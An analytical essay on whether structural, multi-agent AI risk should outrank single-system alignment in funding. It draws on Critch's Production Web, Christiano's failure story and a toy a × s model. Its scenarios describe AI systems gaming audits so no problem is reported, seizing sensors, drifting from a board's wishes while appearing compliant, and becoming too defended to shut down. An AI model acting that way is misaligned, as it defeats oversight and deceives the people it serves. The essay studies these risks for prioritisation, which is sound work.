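# What to prioritize if structural dynamics cause most AI catastrophe risk

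## Structural risk and what it takes to turn it into a priority

Structural risk from artificial intelligence comes from incentives and relations, such as competition, among the people, companies, states and AI systems involved, and not mainly from one faulty system or one malicious user. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left out a good deal. Some researchers have since gone further and hold the structural premise, which is that structural risk makes up most of the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) attributed "the large majority" of the risk to structure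 and compared it to climate change.

The best use of money or a career depends both on where the danger lies and on what additional money or work can do about it. Most AI safety work, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), concerns the robustness, interpretability or alignment of a single system. If structural dynamics cause most AI catastrophe risk, that seems a reason for funders to move money from this work to governance, coordination mechanisms (arrangements that let rivals keep to a course they all prefer, such as a verified agreement), and multi-agent research, which studies how several AI systems cooperate, compete, collude or fight.

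### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. They define misuse as harm that a person causes by using AI unethically, for example by making fake audio or video for automated phishing attacks.

Their main example of a structural harm involves neither fault. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. By collecting and processing data better, one state could track another's submarines and missiles, which had been safe because they were hard to find. The second state, afraid of losing its weapons, then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. War becomes more likely even though every system works as designed, and the fighting need not involve AI.

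*AI Systems of Concern* (2023) bases the distinction on whether the system works as intended and whether its operator means harm. In the structural case, the system works as intended and the operator means no harm, but harm results from how the system interacts with the world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose another test, which is whether changing one agent's behavior, such as by making an engineer more careful or taking a tool away from a criminal, would greatly reduce the danger. They argue that in many situations it would hardly reduce it at all. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow off.

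Incentives also affect AI systems. After a self-driving Uber killed someone in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. At the time, the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that technical improvements would not have been enough unless those pressures also changed. The crash could also reasonably be classed as an accident, so the categories overlap.

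*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It defines structural harms as those that arise from multi-agent dynamics and that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This definition excludes the Uber crash, since one engineer could have left the brake on.

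How much of the total risk is structural therefore depends on the definition. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) doubt that asking for that share makes sense, because they treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. They suggest asking instead how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other interventions. Experts who have to sort risks into categories face the same problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent called multi-agent systems more a catalyst of other risks than a risk on their own, while another suspected that they could be a key mechanism by which people lose control of millions of autonomous agents.

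Krueger's version of the premise is broad. It covers developers who race, cut corners and rationalize doing so, and he warns that "structural" does not mean "without out-of-control AI". If a company releases a dangerous, disobedient system because its rival was about to do so, that is both a structural failure in his sense and an alignment failure. This overlap changes what the premise implies, as discussed below.

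### Single-system alignment and agent-agnostic processes

Single-system alignment means making one AI system do what its developer or user intends. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The definition covers one system and one principal, the person or organization the system acts for. It does not cover what the principal wants, or what happens when many principals, each with an obedient system, want incompatible things. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) says that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective dynamics.

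The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, named those collective dynamics "robust agent-agnostic processes", meaning processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out their steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can be at the front. Someone who wants to keep a single friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

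Critch thinks that some routes to catastrophe have this form, so that aligning or shutting down one system or one company would not stop them. A control loop, meaning feedback that corrects deviations, usually keeps such a process on course. In a market, the loop is competitive pressure, which removes firms that fall behind. Between hostile states, each side deters the other's threats with its own. In another of his stories, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and prepare to retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions and everyone dies. The outcome would be much the same whether the machines launched the retaliation or human officers launched it because of the machines' false report. Critch grants that better detectors would help, but the standing threats are an essential part of the cause.

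### The Production Web

In Critch's best-known illustration, competing technology firms sell software that can manage a business, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that do not adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they can produce everything they need. Software and robots replace almost all the employees, who leave with generous payments. Each company's goal is, loosely, to maximize production in its sector, but its real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices early in the boom. The companies stop using human currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it, and because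 goods are plentiful and cheap, nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered harm. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until humans can no longer live.

Critch tells the story four ways. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the strict ones must loosen theirs or decline. In a fast version, autonomous trading organizations start building factories across the Earth's surface by the beginning of the second year. The competitive pressure to produce is the same in all four, and Critch offers this as evidence that the pressure drives the result, rather than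 any one company's choice. That evidence depends on the stories being plausible. A commenter on the post pointed out that nearly all of them assume an economy that always makes the most efficient change, whereas large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt.

The harder dispute is over what kind of failure the story describes. Either many agents each contributed a little, or competition gradually pushed people out. Critch thinks the two descriptions are compatible, like chemistry and biology. The first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, and the second suggests easing the competition. He calls these remedies "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary".

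A week later, Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) described a scenario that he called similar in many ways and classified as an alignment failure. In it, machine learning takes over factories, finance and defense, and people can judge the systems only by results. Whenever a system cheats, they add sensors and audits and train it to show no problems on those too, until the AI systems' real goal is that nobody ever reports a problem. Eventually the machines seize the sensors. The scenario also includes a race, in which nobody can stop the machinery alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Either story could therefore be counted as structural risk or as alignment failure.

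### Share of risk and value of work

Suppose, though, that the columns were clear and the structural one was much longer. The philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk gives a rule that comes close to turning shares of risk into shares of money. As quoted in *A Critique of The Precipice*, the rule is that the ideal worldwide portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to the total, but only if the risks are equally tractable or we have no idea which is more tractable. The critique objects that Ord estimates the size of the risks at length but hardly discusses tractability, meaning how far extra work would reduce each one. Ord's rule also describes the whole portfolio, whereas a donor who comes late has to look at what others already fund (neglectedness) and needs to know the marginal value, which is how much one more researcher or dollar would reduce risk.

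A simple model, built for this report, illustrates the gap. The numbers are examples, not estimates. Suppose a good outcome requires that individual AI systems do what their principals intend, with probability a, and that people handle the structural problems that remain among those systems and their owners, with probability s. The chance of a good outcome is then a × s.

If alignment goes well with probability a = 0.9 and structural dynamics go well with probability s = 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is 0.45 and the chance of a bad one is 0.55. Structural failure is present in 0.50 of that 0.55 and is the only failure in 0.45 of it, so most of the risk is structural. Adding one percentage point to s raises the chance of success by 0.9 of a point, because it helps only if alignment also goes well. Adding one point to a raises it by 0.5 of a point. A point of s is therefore worth 1.8 times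 as much as a point of a, although structural failure is five times as likely as alignment failure. If a point of s costs more than 1.8 times as much as a point of a, alignment is the better purchase. For example, if a million dollars would buy a tenth of a point of s or a quarter of a point of a, spending it on structural work would raise the chance of success by 0.09 of a point, and spending it on alignment would raise it by 0.125. The donor should then fund alignment, even while accepting that most of the danger is structural.

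The gap widens if the overall outlook is better. With a = 0.98 and s = 0.90, structural failure is still five times as likely as alignment failure, but raising s by a point helps only 1.09 times as much as raising a by a point. The philosopher Adam Elga observes that when the chance of surviving each of two independent risks is above 90 percent, the base rates make only a modest difference to which one it is better to reduce. So the premise matters much for priorities only if s is well below a, and not just because structural failure is the more likely of the two. Nobody has measured s. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" so far.

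MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, also multiply two factors, approximating the value of the future as the chance of surviving times the value of the future if we survive. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* reports that if survival is at 80 percent and value is at 10 percent of the best feasible future, perfecting the second factor would gain 36 times as much as perfecting the first. MacAskill concedes that tractability is the strongest argument against prioritizing the second factor, since it is much less clear how to raise it. The case for structural work has the same weakness. In the example above, perfect handling of structural problems would add 0.45 to the chance of success and perfect alignment only 0.05, but donors cannot achieve either.

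*Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, from Forethought, which also published the two-factor model, draws from such products the rule of thumb that people working on one factor should act as if they were optimistic about the others. By this rule, structural work matters most in worlds where alignment succeeds, so someone who despairs of alignment has little reason to do it.

### When alignment changes the structure

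Alignment also affects the structural factor, an effect the model has so far left out. An AI system that reliably does as it is told may be easier to regulate, or easier to use against a rival. If one more point of alignment (a) changes the structural factor (s) by k points, that point is worth s + a × k, where s is the direct gain and a × k is the gain or loss from the change in s.

| k | Worth of a point of a (a = 0.9, s = 0.5) | Compared with a point of s (worth 0.90) |
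|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | alignment is ahead |
| 0.44 | 0.90 | equal |
| 0 | 0.50 | structural work is ahead, up to 1.8 times the cost |
| −0.3 | 0.23 | structural work is ahead, up to 3.9 times the cost |
| −0.56 | 0 | more alignment achieves nothing |
| −0.8 | −0.22 | more alignment does net harm |

At equal cost per point, alignment work is the better choice when k is above 0.44, even though most of the risk is structural. Between −0.56 and 0.44, it still helps, but less than structural work does. It becomes harmful only when k falls below −0.56, because the damage to s then outweighs the direct gain.

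Raising s can also raise a. The Uber engineers would have had less reason to switch off the brake if their unit had been under less pressure, and Krueger sees competition as the reason developers release systems they have not made safe. If each point of s also raised a by 0.2 of a point, a point of s would be worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 1.0, leaving aside second-round effects, and structural work would be ahead again even at k = 0.5. Anyone who holds the premise in Krueger's broad sense also has reason to doubt that a = 0.9. In that sense, a includes part of the structural risk. It may be low because of the race, and both kinds of work can raise it.

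The a × s model can't capture all of this because it omits misuse and treats each factor as a yes or no. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate functions for misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition. Because competition may weaken safeguards and misuse may involve autonomous systems, the paper combines these functions with a further one, which is still a placeholder. The a × s model is useful for identifying which number people disagree about.

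### Four answers to one premise

The case for moving effort to governance, coordination and multi-agent research requires that k be modest and that changing s by a point take a manageable amount of work. People who make this case usually add that alignment is less neglected, because companies already pay for it to get products that work, so an extra researcher adds little to a. Critch has made a similar argument about where researchers should go.

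Someone can accept a = 0.9 and s = 0.5 and still put single-system alignment first. They must then believe either that raising s by a point takes far more than 1.8 times as much effort as raising a by a point, since treaties and institutions are hard to build, or that k is high. Shah and colleagues give a reason to think k is positive. They say that techniques for aligning a model to an arbitrary target would let governments regulate models with loosely worded specifications that they could not otherwise enforce.

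The view that some alignment work is itself dangerous amounts to a negative k. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, imagines many people who each control an obedient AI that can improve itself and build weapons in hiding. The first to use one without restraint probably wins. He likens this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, but with a growing number of players. A moderate version of this view, with k at −0.3, is a reason to spend less on alignment and choose projects carefully, but only the strong version is a reason to stop.

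Calling alignment necessary but not sufficient means accepting that the model multiplies its two factors, so the product is zero if either factor is. A world of perfectly obedient systems could still end badly, for instance through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. This position fixes the form of the model but leaves the values of a, s, k and the costs open, so two people who hold it can still disagree about where to spend the next dollar.

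Other researchers reject the premise, so they never reach these choices. One commenter on Critch's post agreed that the stories show real problems but insisted that "the bulk of the problem IS about agency", so the post directs attention to the wrong ones. In the model, this is a claim that a is low. With a = 0.4 and s = 0.8, raising a by a point is worth 0.8 and raising s by a point is worth 0.4, so alignment comes first even before considering cost or k.

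Another position accepts that structural dynamics cause most of the risk but denies that they should therefore be the priority. Shah and colleagues reason similarly about their own work. They call structural risks "a much bigger category" than the others, referring to breadth rather than share of catastrophe risk, but set them aside because they often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily supply. Because this argument is about tractability, a government or foundation with other tools could accept it and still prioritize structural risks.

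Someone who rejects the premise and someone who thinks k is high may thus give the same advice, but different evidence would change their minds. Strong evidence that alignment is going well would undercut the first person's case for alignment work, but would not by itself undercut the second's, which rests on how aligned systems could help with treaties, regulation and markets.

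## The case for moving effort to governance, coordination and multi-agent research

People who want to move effort toward structural work usually start with what causes harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain, the system that malfunctioned or the person who misused it. Policy then focuses on the same step, with ethics guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. Governments could often do more by acting earlier in the chain.

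The European railway network before the First World War is a historical example of structural risk. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced each state to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. If that account is right, better engineering would not have helped, because the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. To reduce the danger, several countries would have had to change their timetables, or the war plans that relied on them, at about the same time.

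Within one country, legislatures, agencies and courts can make changes of this kind by setting rules and liabilities that bind every competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the main obstacle is that regulators lack money and expertise. Internationally, no authority can bind every country. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents, but he still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed.

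In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore called for social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists working on AI policy, because their disciplines study how wars, segregation and climate change can happen without anyone wanting them. They also wanted more work on international norms and institutions, which need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring compliance and the political means to punish violators. They admit that all of this might still fail, but they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as cases where states succeeded for at least a while.

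Neither recommendation takes anyone away from engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call the structural perspective a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives. An argument for adding structural work justifies moving people into it only with a further claim about where an extra person does the most good.

### Where the next researcher should go

Andrew Critch has made that claim most explicitly. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he gave his lowest marks to preference learning, which trains systems on what people want, and out-of-distribution robustness, which keeps a system reliable in conditions it did not meet in training, though both look central to single-system alignment. His argument starts with the prediction that companies will fund both fields anyway, because advertisers have always needed to model preferences and technology companies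 cannot roll out products that fail in new conditions.

Critch also treats reliability as almost the only thing that decides when a company launches a product. A company that insists on 99 percent reliability will launch at 99 percent with or without an outside researcher's help, so the help only brings the launch forward. He counts faster deployment as a downside of alignment research because it leaves governments less time to agree on treaties about AI.

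Companies have no comparable reason to solve the problems that arise between them. In a 2020 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, Critch said the most likely source of such risk was externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. He was thinking of competition among many AI systems and many owners, where industry has little incentive to protect everyone else.

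Critch's 2020 post distinguishes externalities caused by a single system from those that arise when several systems interact. Courts can deal with single-system externalities more easily because they can identify a responsible party. Multi-system externalities are also harder to avoid by design. Two imperfectly aligned agents make each other's environment more complex, so each has to spend more of its capacity on the other and has less left for avoiding harm to bystanders. A company that paid to solve this problem would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

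The remaining step in the argument is that fixing one agent doesn't stop the competition. Critch illustrated this in the discussion under his 2021 post about the Production Web, a story in which automated companies gradually crowd people out. He imagined a company whose board has handed management to an automated chief executive. At first the board meets with the system regularly to correct its decisions, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. Even if the system warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, the board tells it to go ahead. Every other board does the same. Each wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman both replied that such stories require a serious failure to align individual systems.

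Critch concluded that one more careful researcher should work on bargaining, cooperation and mutual governance among companies and countries that use AI. He granted that cheaper alignment would make the boards' trade-off less tempting, but he thought a deal among the boards would do more. He said he would send the next researcher to alignment if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, though he did not expect this to happen.

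The argument is about what the next researcher should work on, and Critch was not asking people to leave alignment. He thought almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, and he wanted to correct that imbalance. When others took him to be dismissing alignment, he suggested saying that people should work on both. Similarly, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes work on agents and work on competition as complementary. The advice depends on how many people already do each kind of work, so someone who accepts every step of the argument could reach the opposite conclusion if enough researchers moved.

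### Ten fields, ranked

The 2020 post also shows which technical work Critch had in mind, as it gives each of ten established fields a score out of ten. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective and says that he deferred to almost nobody in setting them. The post grew out of a longer report that he wrote with David Krueger. That report relates 29 research directions to existential risk, according to *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), an announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Critch was a research scientist.

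| Field | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (theory of agency and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
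| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch ranks multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together, near the bottom of his list. He expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Research on cooperation between separately trained systems could prevent conflicts between fleets, but it could also help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people. He gives the field 6 out of 10 for educational value because it shows researchers how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well. So even a strong advocate of the structural view does not recommend all multi-agent research.

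Interpretability, which tries to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people, ranks joint first even though it usually concerns one system at a time. Critch values it partly because companies and states that rely heavily on AI may become opaque to one another. Rivals who cannot tell what each other's systems are doing will find it hard to cooperate or to check that an agreement is being kept.

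His general reason for favoring the fields at the top is that they prepare for what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid some effect on society. Legislators seldom require what looks impossible, and companies can more easily dismiss a demand as unreasonable when the method for meeting it is ten years away than when it is one year away. Researchers can therefore make a future law easier to pass by working on the method now, provided they do not exaggerate how well it works.

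Critch argues for work on computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, because he expects companies that can build powerful, obedient systems to sell them widely. Society would then become too fast and complicated for people to follow, so algorithms would have to supervise other algorithms, and somebody would have to decide on whose behalf and by what rules. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave this problem to future AI systems, because people who had not worked on it could not tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable.

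The drug industry is the model for accountability. A company that develops synthetic viruses needs certification, follows set safety procedures and submits to outside audits. Critch wrote in 2020 that a technology company could privately develop equally dangerous AI under almost no public rules. He hoped that researchers who worked on accountability for AI products would come to expect it of AI companies too.

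Several readers of the 2020 post agreed with its aim but questioned its approach. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, pointed out that regulators already make such companies document every step of development and can keep a product off the market. They could do the same to AI companies without any new research. If he is right, the obstacle is political, and the premise is a reason to prioritize lawyers and campaigners over computer scientists. Daniel Filan, another AI researcher, warned that actual demands for governance are often bad, as when established companies shape rules to keep out new competitors. Critch disagreed with parts of Filan's analysis but agreed that researchers should serve only legitimate demands.

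Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a harder problem for the ranking. Governance demands are stated in ordinary language, for example that a system must be fair. Developers then have to work out which behavior counts as fair, train the system to behave that way and make sure it still does in new situations. Much of this work is part of, or close to, preference learning and robustness, the two fields at the bottom of the table. Critch could answer that companies will develop those methods anyway, but the ranking would then depend heavily on that assumption.

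The scores also go out of date, so a researcher choosing a field today would have to score it again. Critch expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, and he warned that he might lose enthusiasm for the work if it served only commercial or military ends.

### From research to a healthcare company

Four years after the ranking, the same concern had led Critch to a different plan. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) explained why he was building a healthcare start-up, which uses AI to research patients' questions and help them deal with doctors.

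Critch forecast about a 15 percent chance that humanity survives the development of AI. He put 35 percent on extinction after people lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He put a further 50 percent on what he calls industrial dehumanization, in which people keep control at first but industries gradually stop serving them. He placed most of the loss-of-control risk before 2030 and most of the risk from industry between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by about 2050.

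In the a × s model, these figures make a, the chance of avoiding early loss of control, 0.65, and s, the chance of then avoiding industrial dehumanization, 0.15 / 0.65, or about 0.23. If neither factor affects the other, raising s by a point reduces total risk about 2.8 times as much as raising a by a point. Critch's forecast supports structural work as long as raising s by a point takes less than 2.8 times as much effort as raising a by a point.

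Structural work has a much smaller edge in the model under his earlier numbers. In the 2021 discussion he put at least 10 percent on extinction through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, and at most about 3 percent on a takeover by a single power. He considered the race more than three times as likely, but at 10 and 3 percent a point of s is worth only about 1.08 times as much as a point of a, because both chances of success are high. The two sets of categories differ somewhat, but his estimate for loss of control grew much faster from 2021 to 2024 than his estimate for structural catastrophe.

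The 2024 post also explains the structural risk in a new way. In the Production Web, everyone would prefer a different outcome, so a binding agreement could help everyone. Industrial dehumanization depends on people who accept that machines will replace humanity, an attitude Critch calls successionism. Some of them care only about their own goals or their group's, some think humanity deserves to die out, and others regard AI systems as humanity's children. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. He also believes that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. These figures come from his own conversations with hundreds of colleagues, so they are much weaker evidence than a survey.

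If successionists drive the process, obedient AI does not stop it, because it will obey them too. A coordination mechanism also helps less than in the Production Web, because some rivals do not want the course the others prefer. Everyone else would need enough power to overrule the successionists.

Critch proposes strengthening industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Mining, construction, freight and manufacturing, by contrast, could keep going with only machines as customers. Companies that need living customers have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Critch compares this to regulatory capture, with humanity as the special interest group. He also supports social movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry, but he thinks people worried about AI neglect business. As evidence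 for the influence of products, he says the release of ChatGPT raised policymakers' awareness of AGI far more than all the earlier arguments and reports.

He chose healthcare partly because it does good whatever happens with AI. It also forces developers to work out what it means for a system to care for people while respecting their choices. Rival states are less likely to feel threatened by each other's advances in healthcare than by advances in aerospace, or in education and entertainment, which can carry propaganda.

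Critch still spends one to one and a half working days a week on the control problem, through writing, advocacy and philanthropy. He considers early loss of control more imminent than industrial dehumanization but much less neglected than when he started working on it in 2012. He believes he is good at seeing problems about five years ahead, and he wants to be in position before the healthcare industry comes under threat in the 2030s. His choice of focus rests on neglectedness and his own strengths as well as the size of the risk, so a donor or researcher with other strengths could accept his whole forecast and choose differently.

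A reader on the forum LessWrong asked Critch why slow dehumanization would matter if the technology it requires could already kill everyone much faster. Critch replied that extinction completed within a decade would most likely come from loss of control, and that his slower scenario mainly concerns the period up to 2050. The same reader asked how industries that serve people could keep their hold on regulators without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that people have to keep some of that power, including patients' influence as consumers, which he thought was worth defending.

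Another reader doubted that the balance between human and machine industries was the right thing to look at, because machine industries can grow so quickly that anything tied to human bodies soon becomes tiny beside them and easy to ignore. This is the most serious objection. Healthcare's lobbying power depends on its revenue, and if machines take over most jobs, patients may have little to spend unless governments pay for them, which would require governments to be on the patients' side already.

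Another commenter pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. On that view, the world mainly lacks agreement that it is heading for extinction and on which policies would help. AI tools that improve forecasting and public reasoning might achieve more than a healthcare company. One later reader had never believed in the plan and doubted that the post had convinced anyone to join it for the right reasons.

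### What companies have a reason to supply

Critch's 2021 advice depends most on the claim that companies will supply enough alignment on their own. Companies have a reason to make systems do what users ask in ordinary use, because customers notice when a product ignores their instructions. They have less reason to fix a fault that customers cannot see, such as a system that behaves well only while someone is checking. Repeated use may not reveal such a fault until the system has enough power to do serious damage.

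Nisan, a commenter on the 2020 post, pointed out that Critch's argument works only if any product good enough to pass a company's own review and avoid immediate lawsuits is also good enough not to end the world. Nisan did not believe this. If Nisan is right, researchers have to work on single-system alignment as well as on relations among many people and systems, because the market may provide neither.

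The post includes a calculation that shows how demanding the standard could be. Suppose people and companies delegate a task to AI, or deploy a system somewhere new, a million times, and any one of these events could cause a catastrophe. To be 55 percent sure that all of them go well, one needs to be about 99.99994 percent sure of each. At 99.99 percent each, which would be excellent for most commercial products, the chance that all go well is practically zero. The calculation treats the events as independent and assumes that a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, and both assumptions make the result look worse. Critch uses it to argue for studying the basic operations of agents closely, but it is equally a reason to doubt that ordinary commercial reliability will be enough.

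Critch's automated chief executive is a further difficulty for the claim. The board has strong commercial reasons to keep its system aligned, but it gives up the meetings that kept it aligned because they slow the company down. The Uber engineers likewise had a working emergency brake and switched it off. Both companies had a way to keep their systems safe, but competition discouraged them from using it. So companies may have a strong incentive to develop alignment methods but a weak one to apply them.

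The structural premise helps explain that gap, but it does not show who should fill it. Research that made the meetings faster or the brake less sensitive would lower the alignment tax, the extra cost of using the safer system, so more companies could afford to use it. An agreement among competitors would let them all use the safer system at its present cost. Critch prefers an agreement, which is reasonable if competitors can reach one and the tax is hard to reduce.

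Critch also assumes that companies launch a product once it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Christiano suggested that they weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case better alignment research makes the launched product somewhat safer as well as earlier. Critch replied that reliability dominates the decision. The Uber case suggests otherwise, since the engineers traded safety for a smoother ride, although one case is weak evidence about the industry.

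Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked for better arguments about the missing quantities, including how quickly work on each problem would progress by default, how hard each problem is and how much progress on one depends on the other. Critch answered with the Production Web stories, which describe how companies could fail collectively but do not estimate those quantities.

By 2024 Critch relied much less on the claim that companies have incentives to align their systems. He put the chance of fatal loss of control at 35 percent, which hardly suggests that companies have the problem under control. He said instead that enough other people concerned about AI risk were working on it. He also thought regulation was the main thing that could reduce the risk, in particular a strict ban on fully automated AI research and development, so governance came first in his account of loss of control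 too.

Shah accepts that companies have strong incentives to avoid an existentially bad alignment failure, but he disagrees with Critch's priorities. He put the risk of such a failure at about 10 percent if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervened, and said it was that low mainly because of these incentives. This corresponds to a = 0.9 in the model. He was also much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope. If he put s at 0.95, say, a point of alignment would be worth 0.95 and a point of structural work 0.90, so the choice would depend on which took less effort to gain.

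## The case for putting single-system alignment first all the same

Someone who thinks structural dynamics cause most AI catastrophe risk can still put the next researcher or dollar into single-system alignment if progress there also makes structural problems easier to solve, or if reliable AI systems could later help people solve those problems with much less effort.

Most arguments of this kind go back to the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the 2021 post in which Andrew Critch told the story of the Production Web. Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman doubted that competition among obedient systems would end as Critch described.

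Christiano asked how companies that work for their shareholders could end up starving them. An aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any of them. Competition might determine how much the machines produce and invest, but the shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned company would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

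Critch answered with the example of a company whose board, to keep up with rivals, stops meeting with its automated chief executive. He called that system highly aligned because it follows the board's instruction to go faster. Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment, since it keeps the board happy with its decisions while drifting further from what the board wants. Another participant suggested that they disagreed about how much work it takes to correct the system in those meetings. In that participant's view, if a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly off course, and the problem is that competitors will not wait that long. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, alignment researchers have not finished their job.

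Christiano's picture is also generous to companies. As another commenter pointed out, firms try to raise their share price, and doing so can hurt their shareholders. A shareholder may live by a river that the company's factory poisons, or own stock in a rival that the company destroys. An AI system that obediently pursued a company's actual objective could therefore harm the company's owners without any technical fault.

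Some people who put alignment first reject the premise that structural dynamics cause most of the risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Shulman thought reasonably effective alignment of single systems would remove a large majority of the risk. He also thought competition was the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. David Krueger's broad definition counts risk from such competition as structural, so Shulman may reject the premise only under a narrower definition.

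### Honest advisers and a few governments

Shulman's main argument starts from the premise that only a few governments matter. In 2021 he put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries are even more concentrated. The leading powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

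If each government's AI advisers are aligned at least well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, they would tell presidents and ministers that the present course will kill everyone, including those leaders. They would also help officials notice and stop any attempt by a company or its products to overthrow the government. The leading powers are few enough to bargain with each other, and rich enough to pay a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller actors.

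Shulman expects leaders to behave more as they have with nuclear weapons than as they have with climate change. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so it has a reason to do too little, whereas a leader who avoids a nuclear war saves his own life. In the a × s model, his view implies that k, the effect of alignment on the structural factor, is high.

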